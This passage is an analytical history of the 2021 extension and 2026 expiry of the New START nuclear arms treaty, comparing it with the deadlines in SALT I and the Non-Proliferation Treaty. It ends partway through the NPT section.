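Extending the treaty took more steps in Russia, where the law required parliament to consent to Putin's decision. The bill he submitted treated the exchange of notes as a separate international agreement. The Russian Embassy in the USA's *President of Russia Vladimir Putin signed the Federal Law* (2021) describes a law ratifying that agreement, which would need no extra money from the federal budget. Parliament could have voted the extension down, and the treaty would then have lapsed even though both presidents wanted to keep it.

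Russian officials had said they would need weeks or months to approve the extension, but Putin signed the bill three days after it was submitted. Russia in Global Affairs had argued before the inauguration that an extension was still feasible after 20 January if both capitals had the political will. The law did require approval, but the time it took depended mostly on how much the Kremlin wanted the extension. The earlier warnings may have been partly meant to press Washington to decide.

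Without the extension clause, even moving the expiry date would have required an amendment ratified by both countries. A new treaty would also have required negotiators to settle its limits, counting rules and inspections. New START took 652 days from the negotiators' first meeting in Rome on 24 April 2009 to its entry into force on 5 February 2011, and 303 of those days came after the presidents had signed it. If talks on a replacement had started on the day of Biden's inauguration and gone at the same speed, the new treaty would have taken effect in early November 2022, about 21 months after New START's original expiry date and more than eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

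The presidents could not safely have bypassed the Senate with an agreement between themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate stated in its 2010 resolution approving New START that the United States could make further arms reduction agreements only through the treaty-making power. That condition would have left the presidents with only a political commitment to observe the old limits.

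The extension clause alone was not enough to produce a quick decision, since it had been available throughout Donald Trump's presidency and his administration had not used it. The extension took only a fortnight partly because Putin had offered to extend without conditions in December 2019, and Russia had repeated the offer several times since. Defense Daily described the Biden administration as making a no-strings offer that Moscow quickly accepted, but it would be as accurate to say that Biden accepted an offer Russia had made thirteen months earlier.

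### Five years, or one or two

Because Article XIV let the parties choose the length of an extension, Biden's advisers had something to argue about.

Victoria Nuland, whom Biden had picked for a top State Department post, had argued for a short extension the previous summer. In *Pinning Down Putin* (Nuland, 2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, she wrote that Putin was eager to extend because he believed that Ronald Reagan had bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it into an arms race. She thought Washington should use that eagerness to open wider negotiations on nuclear, conventional, space and cyber weapons. It could extend New START "for a year or two" to leave time for those talks, but should not grant a "free rollover". Unlike the Trump administration, she did not want to insist on China's participation from the start. She thought Washington and Moscow should first reach an agreement,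 and could then press China together.

Former Trump officials also wanted a shorter extension. Christopher Ford, who had been an assistant secretary of state, told PBS NewsHour that five years was "a bit of a squandered opportunity". He would have extended the treaty in steps and used each step as a bargaining tool. Billingslea said that a five-year extension gave up all of Washington's leverage. Mike Turner, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, supported an extension but worried about its length because Russia was modernising its forces and building weapons the treaty did not cover. Jim Risch, the leading Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that Putin now had "no incentive to negotiate" and would refuse further discussions.

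On the other side, nearly 30 American arms control experts had written to Biden in November urging a five-year extension without conditions. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said the United States could not do without the treaty's inspections and notifications. In *Extending New START Should Be Just the Beginning*, DuBois, Kalwani and Vaddi (2021) of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the prospect of a five-year extension but thought much remained to be done about arms races with both Russia and China.

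Gottemoeller called the argument for a short extension "the leverage myth". Russia had signalled for more than a year that it wanted the treaty no more than the United States did, so she did not believe it would make concessions to get an extension. She also thought Washington needed the full five years for its own reasons. It was starting to replace its nuclear forces, and without limits on Russia it might end up trying to match Russian numbers and spending far more. She had not been sure Biden would choose five years, because his team was divided.

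These positions rest on different judgments of how badly Russia wanted the extension. OSW's analysts thought Russia wanted it very much, because its leaders feared an arms race against a richer opponent and because the treaty confirmed their country's standing as the equal of the United States. They also pointed to the concessions Russia had made in October 2020. Ryabkov said the extension would give Russia predictability about American programmes, and Gottemoeller wanted something similar for Russian ones.

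OSW's evidence also shows how little Russia was willing to concede. It refused to let the United States verify the warhead freeze, even when Trump's negotiators were threatening to let the treaty lapse. Nuland wanted much more than a freeze, and the Biden administration was in a weaker position to make threats. Psaki and Kirby had just said in public that the treaty served American security, so the administration could not easily have persuaded Russia that it would let the treaty expire a year later.

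Ford's plan also had a legal problem, since Article XIV may have allowed only one extension. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes the extension as resting on a "one-time option" in the treaty. Moscow might have been more flexible in 2021, but Washington would have needed its agreement that a second extension was allowed before using one as a bargaining tool.

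Nuland's plan required only one extension, but it left little time for a new treaty. New START took 652 days, which is longer than a one-year extension and only eleven weeks shorter than a two-year one. Its negotiators could also adapt START I, while negotiators under Nuland's plan would have had to find ways to limit and verify weapons that no treaty had covered.

### How the two cases fared

The table shows when the treaty would have ended under each extension length. The binding period runs from February 2018, when New START's final limits took effect.

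| Extension | End of the treaty | Binding period | What happened around that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 February 2022 | 4 years | Russia invaded Ukraine 19 days later |
| Two years | 5 February 2023 | 5 years | Putin announced the suspension of the treaty 16 days later |
| Five years | 5 February 2026 | 8 years | The treaty expired without a successor |

Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and parliament passed the law the next day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia's participation in New START treaty* (2023). Either of the shorter extensions would have required the two governments to agree on a successor at one of the worst moments in their relations since the Cold War. The people arguing about the length in January 2021 could not have known this, but they knew how long treaties take and that the limits' survival after a short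 extension would depend on events at the time it ran out.

In January 2021 Risch predicted that Russia would decline further discussions, but he was wrong. On 11 February Ryabkov said that Russia was ready to start "without delay" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at a briefing*, 2021). American and Russian delegations met in Geneva that July and again in September. The talks had produced no new limits when Washington suspended them after the invasion of Ukraine. Risch may still have been right that Putin had no reason to concede anything, but the talks were too short to show it.

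The administration's main hope for the five years also failed. Blinken said on 3 February that the United States would use the time to pursue arms control covering all of Russia's nuclear weapons and try to reduce the dangers from China's growing arsenal. The two governments spent most of the five years without negotiating, and when the treaty expired in 2026, there was no agreement on either issue.

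Gottemoeller credited the Trump administration with establishing the principle that the two countries should limit warheads directly, and expected Biden to carry it forward. Washington kept the aim, but Moscow dropped it almost at once. Ryabkov said on 11 February that Russia would rather keep concentrating on deployed warheads. He wanted any agreement to take account of missile defences, and said that verification could not be "universal or limitless". These were largely Russia's positions before October 2020.

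Ryabkov had linked the freeze to a one-year extension, so the offer was bound to lapse once the parties agreed on five years. This does not show that the five-year extension lost Washington the freeze, because Russian officials never had to decide whether to keep the offer open for Biden, or whether to accept verification of the freeze in return for a longer extension. Ford's claim that Biden's campaign promise left Russia with "essentially zero reason" to talk seriously for most of 2020 also rests partly on a guess about what Russia would have done otherwise. As Ford said, Biden did give Russia what it was waiting for. But Russia offered its freeze two weeks before the election, when on Ford's account it had least reason to offer anything.

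Gottemoeller's claim that Russia could not be pressed also cannot be tested for 2021, and the events of October 2020 count somewhat against it, since Russia did move under pressure. Kirby's warning that the United States would understand Russian forces less well without an extension cannot be tested either, though the gap after START I lapsed in 2009 is at least a precedent.

The case for a five-year extension therefore looks stronger than the case for a shorter one meant to preserve leverage, mainly because of the time available. A short extension would have worked only if Russia had agreed within a year or two to limits and inspections it had just refused, and the Senate had then approved them. Otherwise, New START's limits would have ended in 2022 or 2023.

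### The same treaty with a later end date

Ryabkov boasted on 27 January that Russia had got the extension "on our terms", meaning five years with no preconditions or additions, Daily Sabah reported. Two weeks later he said that neither side had made a concession. Both statements are defensible, because Russia had proposed the terms and the United States gave up only the chance to ask for more.

The extension changed only the treaty's expiration date, leaving the central limits, the counting rules and the right to withdraw as they were. The Russian foreign ministry stressed that the treaty would continue as signed, according to TASS's *New START extension enters into force*.

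The extension did not add to the weapons the treaty limited either. The status of Russia's nuclear torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile was no clearer than before, and short-range warheads, stored warheads and all of China's weapons remained outside the limits. A Chinese spokesman welcomed the extension the day after the notes were exchanged. The Biden administration planned to approach China separately instead of seeking three-way talks. Gottemoeller suggested starting with hypersonic missiles and ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, where the three countries were closer to equal, because asking China to match the United States and Russia in warheads might encourage it to build more.

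The parties amended nothing, so the extension left inspection and enforcement unchanged, as Army Technology pointed out. Inspections had not resumed since the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the treaty's commission had not met either. Ryabkov said on 11 February that the two sides had begun working to restart inspections. The extension preserved each side's right to inspect, but the governments still had to agree on how to exercise it.

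The parties also could not extend the treaty a second time, and Ryabkov acknowledged that the time available was "still not very long". The new end date fell more than a year after the end of Biden's term. A one-year or two-year extension would have forced him to deal with the treaty's expiry himself, but by taking all five years he left that problem to whoever won the 2024 election.

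## What the extra five years preserved, and the expiry of February 2026

New START's ceilings stayed in force for all five added years, but the arrangements for checking them did not. Each side could have made up to 90 inspections of the other's bases in that time, but neither made any. The twice-yearly data exchanges continued until September 2022, and notices about individual missiles and bombers until February 2023, so the extension gave each government about two more years of information.

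The table shows when each part of the arrangement last worked. Defense News (2023) gives the date of the treaty commission's last meeting. Wan's chapter *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, in a yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers most of the other events up to the end of 2022.

| Part of the arrangement | Last worked | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
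| Inspections | March 2020 | Both sides paused them in the pandemic, and Russia barred them in August 2022 |
| Treaty commission | October 2021 | Russia called off the meeting planned for November 2022 |
| Talks on a successor | January 2022 | The United States suspended them after the invasion of Ukraine |
| Six-monthly data exchange | September 2022 | Russia suspended participation, and the United States then withheld its own data |
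| Notices about individual weapons | February 2023 | Russia stopped sending them, and the United States stopped that June |
| Central limits | 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired |

### Inspections and successor talks, 2021 to 2022

From mid-2021, the two governments discussed restarting inspections but reached no agreement. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site, and Russia responded by barring all inspections. Russia complained that American travel restrictions, imposed over Ukraine, kept its inspectors from working in the United States, so a restart would give Washington "unilateral advantages".

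Russia cited a clause of the Protocol that lets a party temporarily exempt certain facilities. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department replied that Russia had not named a specific condition at any particular facility. The American reading seems better, since a clause about exempting particular sites is a poor basis for closing all of them. Russia's complaint about access may have been genuine, but the treaty had a commission for settling such complaints. It was to meet in Cairo on 29 November, and Russia called the meeting off the day before. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had decided this "at the political level".

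The talks on a successor had already ended. After Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in June 2021, their governments began a "strategic stability dialogue" to prepare for negotiations. At its third session, in Geneva in January 2022, the American side wanted to discuss limits on short-range as well as long-range nuclear weapons. Ryabkov wanted a "strategic equation" that also covered non-nuclear weapons. Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time and had demanded that NATO admit no new members, which the United States refused.

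Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the immediate reason the extension produced no successor treaty. But the two sides' positions in Geneva had changed little since 2020, so a new treaty would have been uncertain even without the war.

In August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the two governments still agreed on a sentence promising to negotiate a successor to New START. They wrote it for the final document of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Russia blocked the document for other reasons. Each government then set a condition that the other would not meet. The Biden administration said in September that it would not discuss a new treaty until inspections resumed. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in December that the two countries could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring the West's part in the war.

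Most of New START still worked through the first year of the war. The two sides exchanged data in March and September 2022, and in April Russia gave the United States advance notice of a test of Sarmat, its new heavy missile.

### Suspension and countermeasures

Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February 2023, a week after Putin announced it, and stopped sending treaty notices the same day. Putin's conditions for returning to full implementation did not concern American compliance with the treaty. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that he said Russia would not return unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks.

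The Russian foreign ministry promised to keep to the numerical limits "within the life cycle of the treaty", Cordell reported for Reuters, so the promise would end when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia would also continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty instead of suspending it, which would have freed both countries from the limits. Suspension let Russia keep American inspectors out while the United States still considered itself bound, which suggests that Russia continued to value the limit on American forces.

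In March 2023 the United States told Russia that the suspension had no legal effect and that Russia still had to perform every obligation. It responded with countermeasures, steps that would normally breach a treaty but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. It withheld its six-monthly data in March. From 1 June it also withheld telemetry from missile tests and notices about individual weapons, and refused inspections on American territory. *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, a State Department fact sheet of June 2023, described these steps as lawful and restated the US commitment to full implementation by both sides.

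The countermeasures were reversible and left the central limits in place, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The United States also kept announcing missile launches and major nuclear exercises under separate agreements. After the suspension, it voluntarily published its totals of 662 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,419 warheads on them, and urged Russia to do the same (HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*). Russia continued to withhold its figures.

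For the treaty's last three years, the two governments agreed on how many warheads each could deploy but not on why the limit applied. The United States held that the treaty still legally bound Russia to the limit of 1,550. Russia held that it had suspended the treaty in full and was keeping to the limit only because it had said it would.

### Did Russia stay under 1,550?

Wan gives the forces each side declared when New START took effect and in the last data exchange.

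| Category | Limit | Russia, Feb. 2011 | Russia, Sept. 2022 | United States, Feb. 2011 | United States, Sept. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 540 | 882 | 659 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,549 | 1,800 | 1,420 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 865 | 759 | 1,124 | 800 |

The United States had removed 380 warheads and was 130 below the limit. Russia had added 12 and was one below it when its data stopped arriving, so a small change could have put it over.

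The State Department reported to the Senate on compliance every year. For 2022, it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year, though it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded that number slightly at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia had broken the limit.

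A country could slightly exceed the limit without deciding to build up. A submarine's warheads stop counting when it goes into long maintenance and its missiles are removed, and they count again when it returns with missiles aboard. A country only one warhead below the limit has to take warheads off other missiles before the submarine returns to stay within it. New START's notices, data exchanges and inspections would have helped the United States follow such changes. By 2024 it was relying on its own satellites and other intelligence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes the finding of a possible excess to these sources.

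The State Department conceded that even full verification would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of Russian warheads. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. A few extra warheads in a force of that size would have little military value, but a ceiling that one side may have exceeded and the other cannot check is a weaker restraint than the one the Senate approved in 2010. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would observe the limits but declined to provide any information that might settle the American concern.

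Both sides of the 2021 argument could cite the findings. In January 2023 four Republican members of Congress said that Biden had "naively" extended the treaty. The State Department replied in effect that New START still constrained Russian forces and gave Washington insight it would otherwise lack. That was true at the time, when the last data exchange was four months old, but Washington had lost most of that insight by the end of 2024. The constraint weakened less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries had planned the replacement of their nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels.

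### The offer of September 2025

By 2025 the parties had no extension left, and nobody was negotiating an amendment or a new treaty. A political commitment was the only remaining option the two presidents could agree on quickly.

On 22 September Putin said that Russia was ready to observe the central limits for one year after the treaty expired, until February 2027. He said this was "only feasible" if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the existing balance of deterrence (Congressional Research Service, *Extension of New START Central Limits*, 2026). He did not define such steps. Some Russian officials had linked their willingness to keep the limits to American missile defence, so Russia could probably have cited a new American deployment as a reason to stop.

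Putin did not offer inspections or data exchanges. In practice he proposed another year of the arrangement in place since 2023, but without the treaty that Washington said made it binding.

Donald Trump said in early October 2025 that Russia's proposal to keep observing the limits after expiry "sounds like a good idea to me". In January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." On 4 February 2026 the Russian foreign ministry confirmed that his government had never sent a formal answer. The treaty ended the next day, and Trump wrote on social media that instead of extending it, American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty that can last long into the future". He called New START a bad deal that Russia was "grossly" violating, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

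The offer Trump had left unanswered was a one-year promise, which would not have stopped anyone from negotiating a new treaty. In his post, however, he treated an extension and a new treaty as alternatives.

### Whether a treaty with Russia alone still made sense

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in Geneva on 6 February that extending the treaty would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible. He said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward" because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. He called Russia's advantage in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, Liang reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the same point about China and added that Russia was helping it build up.

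China had become a much bigger part of the problem since 2020. The Associated Press reported that its arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 in that time, and the Pentagon expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States should prepare to put more warheads on its existing missiles to deter Russia and China at the same time. Biden's officials had also raised the possibility, although his 2024 guidance on nuclear forces did not order an increase.

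Opponents of a one-year promise, whose arguments the Congressional Research Service collected, said it would stop the United States from starting to load extra warheads, a process that could take several years. They also warned that people would come to expect a renewal each year, which would gradually narrow American choices. Others objected that the promise lacked inspections and left out newer Russian weapons, such as the Oreshnik intermediate-range missile.

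Supporters of the offer replied that the United States could plan and prepare for more warheads during the year without deploying them. They thought Russia could add warheads faster, so an early race would not favour Washington. A promise with Russia would also give the United States more time to decide how to respond to China without also worrying about new Russian deployments. Rose Gottemoeller told senators two days before the treaty expired that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its forces.

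Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists support the claim that a year's delay would have done little harm. Loading bombs and cruise missiles onto American bombers would take days or weeks. Adding warheads to the submarine force would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. A one-year promise would therefore have postponed the quickest steps and part of the work on submarines, and the United States could have dropped the promise at any time. The fear of annual renewals is harder to answer, since a president who had accepted one year would have faced pressure to accept another.

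Another weakness in the administration's argument about China is that limits with Russia had not stopped the United States from talking to China. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, while New START was in force. China broke off those talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. After New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations on reductions and urged Washington to "respond positively" to Putin's offer. A one-year promise would not have brought China into negotiations, but Beijing did not treat it as an obstacle either. Trump seemed to accept this in January, when he said he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

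Experts also disagreed about whether a promise with Russia would strengthen or weaken Washington's position with China. Neither effect seems likely to have been large, because the promise would have lasted only a year and China had consistently refused numerical limits.

### The reported six-month understanding

On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials had discussed informally observing its limits for at least six more months. The officials were meeting in Abu Dhabi, mainly to discuss Ukraine. Less than two weeks later, an American official denied knowing of any such arrangement. The two accounts were more compatible than the headlines suggested.

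The arrangement Axios had reported was only a possibility, and neither president had approved it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, confirmed the next day that the officials had discussed arms control and agreed on the need to start talks soon. Asked about the six months, he said, "It's hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). He said any arrangement would have to be formal.

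On 17 February, when asked about a "gentlemen's agreement" with Moscow, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said, "I know of no such agreement. And that is still in the President's hands" (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia*, 2026). His second sentence suggests that Trump had not decided. Later in 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two countries had had no treaties, unspoken understandings or negotiations in this field since 5 February. Most likely, officials explored a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi and the presidents never adopted it.

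Russia instead made a unilateral promise. Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the central limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said he had reason to believe that Washington was in no hurry to go above them. The United States made no matching promise, although it had made one when SALT I expired in 1977.

Lavrov's condition is also hard to apply. Without data exchanges or inspections, Russia cannot count the warheads on American missiles. It would have to rely on intelligence and on what American officials choose to publish, so it could miss a real increase or suspect one that had not happened.

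### What each side could now deploy

DiNanno reminded his audience in Geneva that the United States had spare nuclear capacity which it could use "if directed by the president". The Federation of American Scientists estimated how much, treating the figures as upper limits:

- American land-based missiles could go from 400 warheads to at most 800.
- American submarines could carry another 800 to 900 in theory. An increase of 400 to 500 is more realistic, since a commander with every missile full has fewer options.
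- Up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers.
- Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers.

If both countries loaded everything they could, each arsenal would nearly double. The federation thought this highly unlikely and expected gradual increases instead.

Congress had prepared one such increase before Putin made his offer. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million toward reopening the submarine launch tubes that the U.S. Navy had disabled to comply with New START. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty's last day. It would take months or years and had opponents within the government.

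Options and budgets are easier to follow than deployments. Either side could have added warheads to its missiles since February without outsiders knowing. Congress also receives less information than it did under the treaty. When the Senate approved New START, it required the president to report Russian breakout plans, certify each year that American satellites could monitor the limits, and submit the annual compliance report. These duties ended with the treaty, and NTI has urged Congress to restore them in its annual defence bill.

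### From February to the Shenzhen summit

After the Abu Dhabi meeting, as the treaty was ending, the American and Russian militaries agreed to resume the high-level contacts they had suspended in 2021. These contacts may help prevent accidents, but they do not limit weapons. Yeaw said the United States had proposed talks on strategic stability with several countries at once. Dmitry Medvedev, who had signed New START and was now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, responded to American criticism of the treaty by saying there would "never be a treaty under these terms". Russia still wanted Britain and France included if China was.

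Neither side had changed its position by the summer. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the United States' readiness to use its spare nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report. DiNanno's speech partly supports this, though he also objected to the treaty's scope. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused dialogue under current conditions.

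The Kremlin began to press harder for talks in the autumn. On 28 September Peskov said that they should have begun "yesterday", because a replacement would need long, meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026)). On 20 October he called the absence of any legal framework extremely dangerous, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026)). The day before, Trump had said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping when they met in China in November.

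Russia's urgency deserves some scepticism. Russia itself had stopped the inspections and data exchanges, and for years Ryabkov had refused to treat arms control separately from the wider quarrel with the United States. Two days before the treaty expired, he said that any dialogue would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia. But Russia had made the only concrete offer to keep the limits, and the United States had not answered it.

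The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no limits and no start date for the dialogue, and it did not mention negotiations to reduce the three arsenals, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that the three governments would continue to coordinate at working level.

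China had stayed away from the 2020 talks, so its presence was new, but it was not asked at the meeting to accept any limit on its weapons. Nine months after the limits on Russia ended, there had been very little progress toward bringing China into a treaty, though some had thought that ending the limits would help.

If Trump had accepted Putin's offer, the promise would still have kept the ceilings in place on the day of the summit, with 78 days left. The leaders would then have needed to renew it almost at once, as opponents of the offer had warned. If talks on a new treaty had begun in Shenzhen and gone as fast as those on New START, the treaty would take effect on 1 September 2028, nearly 31 months after New START expired. A treaty that included China would probably take longer.

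## Fixed renegotiation points: SALT I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol

New START's end date became a deadline for a successor only because the parties had no extension left. The drafters of three other agreements set a deadline on purpose. SALT I's five-year freeze on American and Soviet missiles (1972), the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases each required governments to decide by a certain date what the limits would be or how long they would last.

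| Agreement | Date to decide by | What governments decided | Legal effect from | What held meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 October 1977 | SALT II, signed in June 1979 | Never | Separate promises, until 1986 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 March 1995 | To keep the treaty indefinitely | May 1995 | The treaty itself |
| Kyoto Protocol | 31 December 2012 | New limits for 2013–2020, adopted in December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | Provisional application and domestic law |

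### SALT I: a five-year freeze and a late successor

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty tightly limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze offensive weapons for five years to give the two governments time to negotiate a fuller treaty. According to the text in NTI's *SALT I*, neither side could start building more missile silos after 1 July 1972. At sea, the United States was limited to 710 missiles on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. Each side had to retire older launchers to add missiles beyond its current fleet.

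A freeze needs no time for reductions, so the SALT I limits applied for the whole five-year term. New START's limits would have applied for only three years without its extension. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe the SALT I freeze from the day of signing, four months before it entered into force on 3 October 1972.

The SALT I negotiators postponed the issues they could not settle. The Soviet delegation claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the Americans rejected the claim twice. The Americans wanted a ban on mobile land-based missiles and an agreed definition of a heavy missile, and got neither. Article VII committed both sides to continue negotiating and provided that the interim terms would not prejudice a later agreement. The unequal freeze was probably easier for Washington to accept because the Soviet lead in submarines would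 have legal backing for only five years.

Article VIII of the SALT I Interim Agreement kept the freeze in force for five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures". The agreement had no extension clause. The United States tried to add a penalty for missing the date. On 9 May 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests, and that this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty". The Soviet Union did not sign the statement, but it knew the American position.

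The two sides expected to finish the next treaty before the five years were up. When Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed that it would run from October 1977, when the freeze expired, to the end of 1985, and thought they could finish it in 1975, according to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*. But in May 1977, Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, were still arguing about how many documents there should be. Gromyko wanted a single agreement lasting until 1985, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Vance wanted a treaty to 1985, a shorter-term protocol and a statement of principles for the next round. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past shows that American officials conceded they might miss the October deadline.

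The two sides missed the deadline. The day after the freeze expired, The Press' *Unscheduled summit talks ‘save S.A.L.T.’* (1977) reported that they still had to negotiate a formula for counting bombers with cruise missiles. In November Vance briefed senators on the talks in secret hearings, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published a censored version as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

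Washington did not carry out Smith's threat. It gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty only in December 2001, because it wanted to test missile defences that the treaty banned, as the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Leaving in 1977 would also have allowed the Soviet Union to build more defences, and might well have ended the talks that the threat was meant to speed up.

Instead, shortly before the freeze expired, each government announced separately that it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. These were political commitments like the one Russia offered in 2025, but here both sides made them and were already working on a successor agreement.

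Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, 623 days after the freeze expired. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, international law still barred each signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it would not ratify. Carter and Brezhnev went further and promised to observe the treaty as long as the other side did. In 1982 Ronald Reagan, who had called SALT II "fatally flawed" as a candidate, said he would not undercut it or the expired freeze as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

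The deadline may have helped to break the deadlock in May 1977. But both governments promised to keep the limits, and those promises lasted longer than the freeze. Once the promises were in place, missing the deadline did little harm to either government, and they took another 20 months to sign.

They also had some effect on behaviour. In 1985 Reagan had a missile submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, dismantled to keep the United States within SALT II's limits. He accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new type of missile and of encrypting its test data. But he also said on 27 May 1986 that Soviet forces were within a few launchers of the treaty's ceilings for missiles with several warheads (Reagan Library, 1986). If he was right, the Soviet Union had built almost up to those ceilings without exceeding them.

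Those ceilings limited launchers, not warheads. The United States had developed missiles with multiple warheads before the talks opened in late 1969, and the Interim Agreement did not restrict the use of multiple warheads. By Reagan's count, the warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 in 1979 to over 9,000 in 1986. Keeping the old limits did not prevent this increase, and formally extending them would not have done so either.

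SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. That month Reagan said he would continue to honour it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Five months later he decided to stop basing American forces on the SALT limits. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that critics of the treaty pointed out it would already have expired. The expiry date was therefore useful to people who wanted the limits to end, even though it had no legal force. Reagan did not expect to exceed a ceiling until late 1986, when the Air Force would equip its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles.

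After the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in 1977, no treaty limiting strategic offensive arms entered into force until START I in December 1994, 17 years later. START I's first ceilings applied only from 1997.

Of the three agreements, SALT I is the closest to New START, because the same two sides were limiting the same kinds of weapon. The main difference is that SALT I had no inspections. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other means of its own, so when the agreement expired in 1977, a promise to keep the limits preserved nearly as much as the agreement had. When START I lapsed in December 2009, a similar promise would not have given American inspectors any right to stay in Russia.

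### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: one decision after twenty-five years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. It has nearly 190 parties and recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

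Some of the states giving up the weapons did not want to do so for ever on a promise of negotiations. Article X therefore called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty would continue. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, quote the options: the treaty would continue indefinitely, or the parties would extend it for "an additional fixed period or periods". The wording allowed three outcomes:

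- Indefinite extension would take the question of duration off the agenda.
- With one fixed period, the treaty would presumably end when that period did, because Article X does not mention a second conference.
- A series of fixed periods could have turned the single decision into a recurring one.

The article did not include ending the treaty in 1995 among the options, and it did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to decide.

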